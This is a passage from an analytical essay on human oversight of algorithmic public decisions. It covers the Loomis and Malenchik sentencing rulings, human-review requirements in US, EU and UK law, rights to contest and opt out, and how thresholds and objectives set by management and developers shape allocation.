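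Refusing the bookkeeper's course probably falls outside the core, because a refusal is neither coercive nor irreversible. However, Engin and colleagues list a single welfare determination among their typical examples and leave the exact boundary to later work. Stopping her benefit would be more likely to belong in the core. Engin and colleagues also recognise harms that no reviewer can see, because they appear only across thousands of decisions that are each defensible. For these harms they want continuous monitoring of the whole population, which a caseworker with one file cannot provide.

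### When the machine predicts better

Suppose a trial finds that the algorithm is right about 92 job seekers in 100 and the caseworkers, working alone, about 85. A caseworker who is worse on average can still be better in the few cases where she has learned something decisive. If she overrides five recommendations, correcting four mistakes and making one new one, accuracy rises to 95. If she overrides twenty, correcting all eight mistakes but making twelve new ones, it falls to 88. The argument from unseen facts therefore justifies overrides based on a specific fact that the algorithm lacked, but not a general power to second-guess it. It does not justify any overrides if the algorithm has all her information.

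Better predictions do less to weaken the argument from individual justice. A more accurate estimate of who will finish a course does not settle whether the service should hold a man's earlier departure against him. People also disagree about the correct answer, so there is no agreed list of answers to test a machine against. But the argument would be weaker if software could weigh the purpose of a rule against the circumstances of a case as well as a good official can. Engin and colleagues treat that possibility as unresolved, so they do not rest their principle on it.

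The case for having an answerable human decide holds however much automated systems improve, because it does not depend on the quality of their output. But keeping the decision with a human may mean accepting more mistakes. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that a government also fails the public if it declines a system that would materially improve outcomes.

Engin and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call the accountability-capability paradox. As a system gets better, officials have less reason to question it and come under more pressure to defer. A reviewer who would be foolish to disagree then bears responsibility for a decision she hardly makes. Engin and colleagues want institutions designed to keep human authority present however capable the system becomes, but they do not work out how this would look in a welfare office. Without such a design, reviewers may have final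 authority in name only and still take the blame.

### How discretion let risk scores into sentencing

American courts have cited the judge's discretion as a reason to allow risk scores. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), an Indiana trial judge had referred to a defendant's scores on assessments of reoffending risk and substance dependence. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence, holding that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it. Judges may not treat scores as aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which are reasons to lengthen or shorten a sentence, but may consider them when deciding how an offender serves it, such as whether to suspend part of it.

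*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how the tool had weighed his answers. He also argued that using a score based on data about groups denied him an individualised sentence.

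The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both objections. COMPAS was only one of several considerations, so the judge could disregard a score that did not fit the defendant, and the court expected judges to use this discretion. It suggested that a challenge would be stronger if the score had determined the sentence. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limitations.

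Here the argument from individual justice supports using the algorithm. The score describes a group, but the court may allow it because the judge relates it to the individual. This reasoning is sound only if the judge can tell when a score does not fit the defendant, and the secrecy of COMPAS made that harder. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. If so, the score neither harmed nor helped in this case, but an outsider could hardly verify the claim. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, including court cases on such tools, observes that many policies treat oversight as what makes a government algorithm permissible.

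### What the law expects a reviewer to be able to do

"Discretion" says little about a reviewer's time, training or information. Newer rules are more specific, although they use the reviewer for different purposes.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* explains that the state's privacy regulations apply to technology that a business uses to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision. A business stays outside these rules if a human is sufficiently involved. Under section 7001(e), as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this means the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

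Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, brings the reviewer in later. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that never came into force, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, so a business does not avoid it just by having a person decide. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools that only organise or present information for human review.

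After an adverse outcome, a person may ask for meaningful human review, which the business must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider primary evidence, and be trained for the review. She may not default to the system's output, and she must have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The judge in *Loomis* might not have met this last requirement.

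Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and access to public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

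Under the GDPR, a separate question is whether a decision is "solely" automated. A document from the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, summarises the SCHUFA judgment as covering decisions that depend mainly on an automated score, even if a human makes the final decision. Human approval at the end is therefore not enough to take a decision out of this category.

According to the Dutch regulator's draft guidelines, reviewers need access to all the relevant facts, including ones the algorithm did not use, and enough time, competence and authority to act on them. The draft sets no minimum time, because the right amount depends on the decision. It suggests having reviewers sometimes decide before they see the algorithm's output, and occasionally giving them a deliberately wrong recommendation to test whether they notice. The regulator had issued its guidelines by 31 July 2025, according to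 Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 states explicitly in British law what the Dutch regulator infers from the word "solely". Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. In its guidance on AI, it also says they should weigh the recommendation against all the available input data and any additional factors.

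### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027, covers discipline and dismissal at work (full text in CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026). It exempts gig workers, as the National Law Review notes. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and if it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

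This lets the reviewer veto the system's output but not decide the outcome. An employer barred from using a productivity score could still dismiss the worker on other evidence, even if the reviewer opposed the dismissal.

The duty is also weaker than it looks. An earlier version required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Under the final text, the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output, or with other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. In the Dutch regulator's warehouse example, a reviewer could check the clock-in records, confirm that the employee was late, and never learn about the dentist. Checking the same data would catch a score attached to the wrong employee, but not a fact missing from the data.

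### Four minutes and no file

Suppose the employment service cuts the caseworker's review from fifteen minutes to four. She has the authority to override the recommendation and has completed a course on the algorithm, but she sees only the recommendation and the score, and cannot open the bookkeeper's file. Several of these rules would not apply to a public employment service, so the table compares only what they require of a reviewer.

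| Standard | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Fails | She cannot analyse other relevant information |
| Colorado, meaningful human review | Probably fails | She considers no primary evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | May pass | She understands the output and can override it |
| Dutch guidance | Fails | She lacks both time and facts |
| UK guidance | Fails | She cannot consider the input data |
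| SB 947, corroboration | Fails | She has nothing to corroborate the output with |

Authority alone satisfies none of these rules. Article 14 is the easiest to satisfy because it concerns what the system allows an overseer to do, and sets no minimum time and no duty to read a file. A regulator might still object under Article 26 that four minutes without a file is not the "necessary support". Colorado's result is uncertain. According to Ogletree Deakins, the reviewer must consider relevant *available* primary evidence, and a business could argue that evidence it never collected is not available.

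If the screen also showed the bookkeeper's form, the caseworker could compare the score with the entries and would probably satisfy SB 947 within her four minutes. To learn about the day-care place, she would still have to call the bookkeeper, and only the Dutch guidance expressly addresses whether a reviewer can contact the affected person.

A reviewer's authority may be weaker than it appears. The Dutch regulator describes a handbook for employment-service staff in Poland, which stated that the system recorded every change. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. A caseworker in that office would have the right on paper to override the algorithm, but might also fail the Dutch test on authority.

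### Which reviewer one gets

If reviewers have real authority, people in the same position will get different results. The bail magistrates in Harris County show how large the differences can be. One job seeker gets a course because her caseworker asks about day care, while her neighbour gets counselling only because a different caseworker does not ask.

Defenders of reviewers reply that consistent error is no fairer than correcting only some errors. Suppose the service wrongly refuses 300 people a course because a box is missing from the form. Without overrides, all 300 go without. If caseworkers can override refusals and half of them ask the right question, about 150 people get a course. The others have a real complaint, but withdrawing those 150 courses would not help them. Like Robodebt's averaging, a rule that refuses both the man who nursed his wife and the man who got bored with his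 course treats people alike only because it ignores relevant differences between them.

This reply assumes that reviewers differ because some of them correct mistakes. In Harris County, much of the disagreement looked more like magistrates following different private policies, which makes the outcome depend on who hears the case, on top of any errors the common rule would have made. Places are also limited, so each course that a caseworker awards by override takes a place from someone else, who will never know why she lost it. If she had the better claim, the override has made matters worse.

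A service can make outcomes depend less on which caseworker reviews the case without banning overrides. The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to be able to justify both accepting and rejecting an output, and suggests that several people share difficult decisions. Written reasons would help management distinguish a caseworker who found a missing fact from one who prefers younger applicants. But if only overrides need reasons or a second signature, a caseworker with four minutes will usually agree with the algorithm because it's easier. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the recommendation, would avoid creating that incentive.

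## The case for giving affected people power over the decision

The bookkeeper cannot make her caseworker ask about day care. If the caseworker doesn't ask, the service saves a few minutes and the bookkeeper stays unemployed. The person harmed by a mistake has the best reason to look for it, and often knows the fact that would reveal it. Supporters of giving affected people more power draw on two traditions, one concerned with fair procedure and the other with domination.

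### The procedural argument

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away certain benefits without due process, which usually means telling the person why and giving her a hearing. In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron (2008) argued that automation undermined both protections. Many systems kept no record of the rules they had applied, so agencies could not give proper reasons, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. In Colorado's benefits system, one of her main examples, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. Some denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

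A patient who was told only that she was ineligible had little chance of finding such an error. Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. With the audit trail, the patient's lawyer could check the statute for the asset limit and find that it wasn't there.

This costs money, and American courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against the person's interest and the mistakes it would prevent. Automation changes that calculation because one error in a rule can affect many people. Suppose a faulty rule denies people a benefit worth 2,000 euros, and finding the fault takes an expert who charges 6,000. One claimant's appeal does not justify the expense, but if the rule has wrongly refused 400 people, 800,000 euros are at stake. The other 399 gain only if the agency also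 repairs the rule and reopens their cases, rather than correcting only the file of the claimant who appealed.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge automated decisions, including those made by companies. They classify such rights by whether the law spells out the steps of a challenge or leaves them open, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive standard for judging a decision wrong.

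The second distinction matters more to the bookkeeper. She can prove that the form misdescribes her if it does, but if she thinks the 25 per cent threshold is unfair, a purely procedural right gives her a hearing where nobody can say what she would have to show to win.

### The argument from domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a person as dominated if someone else can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes, because he could start at any time. By the same reasoning, a job seeker who gets a course from a sympathetic caseworker is still in a weak position if she would have had no remedy against an unsympathetic one.

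This argument counts against a reviewer's unchecked discretion as much as against the thresholds management sets for the software, so giving the reviewer the final say does not satisfy it.

A supporter of the deployer may reply that parliament already checks the service. Pettit would partly agree, since he does not consider interference arbitrary if the people subject to it can effectively control it. But elections are a poor check on a threshold that excludes a few hundred people and that most voters have never heard of. Pettit therefore also wants people to be able to contest particular decisions, which is a weaker power than a veto. If every job seeker could decide her own case, the service would face up to 10,000 claims on 3,000 places.

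### From notice to bargaining

The law could give the bookkeeper powers ranging from being told about the algorithm to negotiating over its design. Notice is the weakest, because knowing that an algorithm was used changes nothing in her case, but without it she would be unlikely to think of using the other powers. An explanation lets her see which entries counted against her and prepare an objection, but the service still judges whether its own reasons are good enough.

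A correction can change the result, but only by changing the data. Once the service unticks "care duties", the algorithm recommends a course, but the service still controls the formula and the thresholds. It may also refuse the correction because the entry is technically true. She still looks after her father and has only found someone to do it during the day.

An affected person who can request a human review can present facts that the form has no box for. But the service chooses the reviewer and decides how much time the review gets, and the reviewer normally has to apply the service's rules.

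If the bookkeeper opted out, a caseworker would decide her case without a score, under the same policy and with the same 3,000 places to give. She wouldn't have to be refused first, as she would with a review, but she might do worse than with the algorithm.

Requiring consent reverses the default. Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 job seekers answer a letter about the algorithm. If job seekers have to opt out, the algorithm handles at least 9,700 cases, whereas if they have to consent, it handles at most 300. The service would still set the policy for everyone else, and it could pressure people to consent by making the alternative slow.

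Only collective bargaining gives affected people a say in a system's aim and thresholds. An association could negotiate a lower threshold for everybody, including people who never open their letters. But negotiators need something to withhold, as workers can withhold their labour. Job seekers who stay away from the employment service mostly hurt themselves.

This order reflects how much of the process each power formally covers. In practice, an hour with a reviewer who can award a course may help someone more than the right to opt out, if opting out means waiting six months in a queue.

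### What the law provides

Recent laws combine these powers in different ways, and several provisions are only now taking effect. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Provision | Main powers | What stays with the deployer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Notice, explanation on request, opt-out | Choice to offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out | Compliance due 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
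| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Refusal of reviews that are not commercially reasonable | Effective 1 January 2027, but a court order limits enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | The decision and any review of it | Unclear before the main high-risk duties apply on 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, human intervention, contestation | Wider freedom to automate | In force |
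| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanation, human review, consultation | Design of the system after consultation | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

California comes closest to giving people a right to refuse the technology. Its rules cover decisions on matters like loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. As Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) points out, a business that must let people opt out will probably need a second process that works without the technology.

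However, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, according to the National Law Review. So the business chooses which power its customers get, and appeals will usually be cheaper. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000. Its staff must decide 500 cases by hand if 5 per cent of all applicants opt out, but review only 100 if 5 per cent of the refused applicants appeal.

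Further exceptions cover hiring and the allocation of work and pay. Mondaq explains that these exceptions remove only the opt-out, leaving notice and access in place, and that an employer loses the hiring exception if its tool discriminates or measures something unrelated to the job. A job applicant may therefore have a right to learn about the algorithm but no right under these rules to avoid it or to appeal.

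Colorado's act grants most of its rights only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price. The business must then describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days, and must explain how to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. But the act does not require businesses to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". In a comparable private case, the bookkeeper could dispute the tick in the box but not the 22 per cent. The act also does not define "commercially reasonable", so a company that makes thousands of small decisions could argue that a proper review would cost more than most of them are worth, although together they may matter a great deal to the people refused.

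Enforcement is the larger problem. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, usually after giving the business 60 days to correct the violation, and the act creates no new right to sue. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

Even that official cannot act for now. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a federal court order of April 2026 protects businesses from enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned request to block the law. The plaintiff has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file that request, and Colorado had not adopted them by 10 November. If a business wrongly denies someone a review in January, probably nobody will be able to enforce her right under the act, though she can still sue under older laws, for instance if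 she suspects discrimination.

Colorado's earlier act relied more on deployers to find their own faults. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from broad governance duties and impact assessments to disclosures, correction and review. This gives individuals more to do while the state checks less, so stronger individual rights do not necessarily come with stronger state oversight.

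Article 86 of the EU's AI Act helps people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives her no right to a new decision. It is unclear whether she can already use this right to an explanation, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk.

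Britain used to allow solely automated decisions with significant effects only on the few grounds in the GDPR. The 2025 act permits them more generally, except where they use especially sensitive data. It requires the deployer to inform people, hear their views, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. People have therefore lost some of their power to prevent an automated decision and must rely more on challenging it afterwards. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office spoke to employers and found a need for more transparency and more consistent human involvement. The Office consulted on draft guidance until 29 May.

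The Platform Work Directive gives couriers and drivers the broadest set of powers. It requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and that the platform give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, compensate the worker. Self-employed workers have these rights too.

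Platforms must also inform and consult the representatives of employed workers about new automated systems and major changes to them. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help the representatives. This falls short of bargaining because the platform may go ahead after consulting them. The directive works through national law, so a courier in a country that missed the December deadline generally cannot enforce it against a private company.

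### Do people find a human decision fairer?

Most of these laws assume that people want a human to take part in the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists. Nineteen judged the decision-maker's ability partly by whether a human was involved, and 20 cared about the basis of the decision, including which rule they had supposedly broken.

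The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 people, each of whom read one of eight versions of a scenario. In half the versions, the system flagged an address and a civil servant decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the others, the system's output led directly to a warning. The versions also differed in whether the system used probabilities or fixed rules and whether its data came from public registers or cameras. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process, on seven-point scales coded from −3 to 3.

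The civil servant's presence made a large difference. It accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in ratings of ability and 18 per cent of the variation in ratings of benevolence, and fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher when she was present. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49, so participants still did not think that the city cared about the owner's interests. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data significantly affected perceived integrity by itself.

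Two earlier experiments found no significant difference between automated decisions and decisions that a human supervised. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people respond better to a human who makes the final decision than to one who only monitors the system. This is plausible, but their experiment did not compare the two roles.

The participants judged a stranger's case, with a warning letter at stake, and might have reacted differently to losing their own income. No version gave the owner a right to reply, correct data or opt out, so the results support having a human decision-maker more than giving affected people power. The results also concern perceptions, so a city could probably get the same ratings by describing a civil servant as careful even if that person approves every warning.

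### Huq's objection to a right to a human

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a human decide. Real officials are also biased and cannot always explain their decisions, yet critics often compare a flawed algorithm with an ideal official. People who want accuracy should have whichever process makes fewer mistakes. Designers can also build automated processes that give people reasons or a chance to be heard. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, a standard meant to include due process, privacy and equality.

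His argument does not apply to notice, explanation or correction, which do not require a human decision-maker. It also need not apply to a right to contest, because a challenge can end with a repaired system instead of an official's judgement.

Calibration in the narrow statistical sense would not protect the bookkeeper either. A score of 22 per cent is calibrated if 22 in every 100 people who receive it find work, even if no one in the group has a 22 per cent chance, as is the case for the job seekers whose forms match hers. An auditor who tested calibration would find nothing wrong, but anyone who had found day care could have explained what the form missed. Huq's standard is broader, but someone still has to discover that a system fails it, and the people the system refuses are well placed to do so.

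The objection is much stronger against human review on request. If reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct, the right to request a review makes people worse off as a group, and because places are limited, those who ask for a review gain at the expense of those who don't. Whether to offer human review therefore depends partly on how well reviewers perform.

### Opting out with nowhere to go

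A right to refuse is worth little without an acceptable alternative. A borrower can try another bank, but as Yurrita and colleagues point out, people have no alternative to dealing with public administration.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related criticism, although it is about AI's influence on major life choices, not legal opt-outs. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for life-transforming choices that a person cannot undo. Ji argues that a system can make a path look suitable and realistic before a person has had a chance to question it. If she accepts, she appears to have chosen the path when she in fact drifted into it.

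More options do not solve this problem, because the illusion, according to Ji, "can arise amid abundant options". The bookkeeper might accept counselling, apply for the cleaning jobs her counsellor suggests, and leave accounting for good without ever deciding to. Ji also observes that rights to reverse an algorithmic decision usually begin after someone else has set the goal. The bookkeeper can contest her exclusion from the course, but the form had no question about whether she wanted to stay in accounting. Ji argues that such mistakes harm disadvantaged people most, since they have less money and time to recover and fewer people to advise them.

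The lack of another provider is the easier problem to solve, because a public service can offer an alternative within the same office. The bookkeeper does not need a second employment service if she can ask for a decision without the score and get it just as quickly, with the same chance of a place. The opt-out is of little practical use if the manual route takes four months and the automatic one two days. A regulator could check whether the two routes are equivalent by comparing waiting times and results for people who opted out with those of similar people who did not.

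Ji's criticism is harder to answer with an opt-out, since a caseworker can steer someone as easily as an algorithm can. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often people drift in this way. Some of its proposals would suit an employment service, such as recording the assumptions behind a recommendation, showing people the alternatives before they commit, and giving them a second chance if the path fails. The service could tell the bookkeeper about the payroll course when it offers her counselling, and reopen her case after three months. She would then have a better chance of noticing that the service's goal for her, any job within three months, was never her own.

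## The case for control over whether and how a system is adopted

People who care most about adoption and design think that choosing a goal, such as "any job within three months", matters more than having the final say on a single case. They argue that whoever sets the goal, picks the data, sets the threshold and funds the places controls more of the 10,000 outcomes than any caseworker or appeal official.

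### Four hundred places

An example with invented numbers shows how this could be true. The service adds an intensive retraining programme with 400 places for the same 10,000 job seekers. It fills the places starting with people who score 25 per cent and working upwards. In this range, 100 people have each whole-number score, so everyone who scores 25, 26, 27 or 28 per cent gets a place.

Caseworkers may change 2 per cent of the 10,000 recommendations, or 200. Each swap takes two changes, so they can replace at most 100 of the algorithm's 400 choices. At least 300 therefore stand, whatever the caseworkers think of them.

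If management lowers the threshold by one point, the 100 people at 24 per cent get in and the 100 at 28 per cent drop out. That moves as many people as the caseworkers may move in total. Lowering it by three points brings in 300 people, including the bookkeeper at 22 per cent, and displaces 300 others.

Management can also redefine "good prospects", for instance as a job that lasts at least a year. The developer then retrains the algorithm and everyone gets a new score. Each name replaced on the list of 400 changes two recommendations, one for the person removed and one for the person added. If the old and new lists share 120 names, 560 recommendations change. If they share fewer than 300, the new definition changes more recommendations than the caseworkers' whole allowance lets them change.

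| Change (invented numbers) | Gain a place | Lose a place | Recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers use their full 2 per cent | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Threshold falls by one point | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Threshold falls by three points | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| New definition, 120 names in common | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| Budget for 200 more places | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The result depends on the 2 per cent cap, since caseworkers without a cap could rewrite the whole list. The table also counts changes without measuring their benefit. Someone at 24 per cent may gain about as much from the programme as someone at 28, so a hundred such swaps might do little for employment. A caseworker who uses her swaps in cases with decisive facts could do more good with fewer changes. The table measures control over the list, and its figures would be the same if management's changes made the list worse.

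### What comes before the targeting rule

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, describe these earlier choices formally. The best result a planner can achieve is

V*(D, u, α) = max over π of E[u(y, π(x))], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

The rule π uses a person's recorded features, x, to decide whether that person gets help. D is the population data, which includes the features the planner collects and the outcome, y. The function u gives the value of helping someone with that outcome, and α is the share of people the programme can serve. Most researchers take D, u and α as given and look for the best π. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat all three as choices and consider them at least as important as the rule.

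Researchers used German labour market records to simulate a profiling system in which a service gives extra attention to people at risk of more than a year's unemployment. Most of the gain from better prediction came from one group of facts, people's past dealings with the employment agency, and further data added little. The researchers did not know the real costs, but if each group of facts cost as much as serving another 5 per cent of job seekers, the service should buy the most useful data first and then spend on capacity.

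Their second study, on cash transfers in Ethiopia, shows how much the recommended spending depends on u. It used a survey of 4,694 households and assumed that checking a household's poverty cost 13 dollars and a transfer 100. If success means the number of poor households reached, spending on data and on recipients should grow together. The study then used a standard measure that gives money more weight the poorer the recipient is. With the study's settings, 100 dollars for a household living on 500 dollars a year counts about seven times as much as for one living on 1,000. Under this measure, much of the early budget should go into data. Both measures favour the poor, and a voter might well approve of either without realising that they lead to different programmes.

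Another such choice is which risk group to help. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), which also uses German records, compares policies that an employment service might follow. One helps the 25 per cent of cases with the highest risk of long-term unemployment, and another helps the middle 50 per cent, as the Austrian service allegedly did. These groups do not overlap, so the two policies help entirely different people even with the same algorithm and scores.

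The paper also reports research by Desiere and Struyven on the Flemish employment service, whose model wrongly classed migrants, older people and disabled people as high risk more often than other people. A higher threshold for high risk reduced this disparity, and a more accurate model increased it. A caseworker who corrects one file at a time would struggle to notice either effect.

### Who picks the objective

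In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that research on fair algorithms tends to take the decision-maker's objective for granted. Predictive parity, a common test of fairness, is met when the people selected from each group do equally well on average by the decision-maker's own measure. An employer that cared only about profit and could predict productivity perfectly would pass by definition, regardless of how its hiring affected inequality.

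Kasy and Abebe illustrate this with data on COMPAS, the risk tool from the *Loomis* case. They compared three sets of scores: the real ones, a set adjusted by one point in favour of Black defendants and against white ones, and a set that predicted reoffending perfectly. The perfect scores met the parity test in full. But the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants was about 23 days with the perfect scores and 12 with the adjusted ones. Average jail time for all defendants was also longest with the perfect scores. The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features received their scores more or less at random, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

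They therefore ask who owns and controls the data, and who chooses the algorithm and its objective. To measure this power, they work backwards from decisions to the values that would justify them. Suppose a place costs c and improves a person's outcome by Δ, and the service gives a weight ω to gains for that person. A service that maximises weighted benefits offers the place when ω × Δ is greater than c, so an offer implies a weight above c/Δ and a refusal implies a weight below it.

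Suppose again, with invented figures, that a place costs 2,000 euros. The bookkeeper would earn 8,000 euros more with a place but is refused one, which implies that the service gives each euro she gains a weight below 0.25. A younger man would earn 4,000 euros more and gets a place, which implies a weight above 0.5. The service is acting as if a euro for him were worth more than twice as much as a euro for her.

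Nobody at the service may have intended this. Its algorithm predicts who will find a job, so management may not know that she would gain twice as much as he would. The weights are still useful because they express a technical setting as a statement that the bookkeeper's association could ask management to defend.

### What the developer decides

According to INET Oxford's *The Means of Prediction*, a summary of Kasy's 2025 book, control over the objectives of AI depends on control over data, computing power, expertise and energy. An employment service has data but often lacks the expertise, so it buys that from a developer, who then makes many small decisions about the system.

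Some of these choices are defaults. COMPAS classes scores above 4 as medium or high risk. A court that adopts these labels also adopts the cut-off, and a judge who reads "medium risk" may never ask why it was set there. In the employment service, the developer might supply a form without a box for day care because its last customer did not want one.

The contract determines how much the deployer can change later. Management can move a threshold in an afternoon if the software has a setting for it. Predicting a different outcome means retraining the model, and if only the developer can do that, it can charge what it likes. A confidentiality clause can also prevent a willing deployer from showing the model to outside experts.

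The service has the most influence before it signs a contract, while several suppliers are still competing for it. After three years, its forms, staff training and records all fit one product, and switching is expensive. Before signing, it should therefore secure the right to change targets and thresholds, test the system on its own data, publish the results and move its records to another supplier. Otherwise, the developer will in practice hold some of the authority to set policy that parliament may have given the service.

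### Green's two criticisms

Green approaches adoption by asking what governments gain when they require a human reviewer. Of the 41 policies in his survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14, including the *Loomis* and *Malenchik* rulings, stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term precisely.

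His first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. A reviewer who approves everything may be enough to escape a rule against solely automated decisions. According to the research he cites, reviewers with real discretion tend to override recommendations they should have accepted, and neither explanations nor training reliably solves the problem.

The second criticism is that a requirement for human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. If lawmakers trust an algorithm so little that they want officials to override it often, Green thinks they should have it improved or stop using it. He finds the same evasion in *Loomis*, where the court accepted the score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

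Human review also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the technology blamed its users. So did the police chief, who cited sloppy investigative work even though, by his own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not decided that the department should use such a system.

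According to Green, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as just a "second opinion" for caseworkers.

The second criticism would be much weaker if reviewers turned out to be good at catching errors, but part of it would still hold. A perfect reviewer could stop the police from arresting the wrong person and still do nothing for people who object to facial recognition on every street. Her corrections would also make the system more accurate, and therefore easier to defend.

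### Written reasons, then a vote

Green proposes institutional oversight, which means reviewing whether and how an organisation may use a system, before and during its use. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. He would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. To be trusted, the algorithm would have to be tested on the actual task, have transparent code and training data, and meet stricter standards where mistakes do more harm.

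| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test them together. Green suggests running experiments first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency should adopt the system only if it improves the officials' decisions, and would then keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

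The agency would then publish its report and could not use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. His model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must describe its uses, effects and rules in a public report. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and approves or rejects the plan.

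For state and federal agencies, he proposes something like the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency announces a rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This gives the public much less power than the Cambridge ordinance, which lets the council reject a system, because an agency that has answered its critics can usually go ahead unless a court stops it.

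Under either procedure, the employment service would have to defend its three-month target and its 25 per cent threshold before anyone received a score. It would also need evidence that caseworkers with fifteen minutes per file improve the recommendations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

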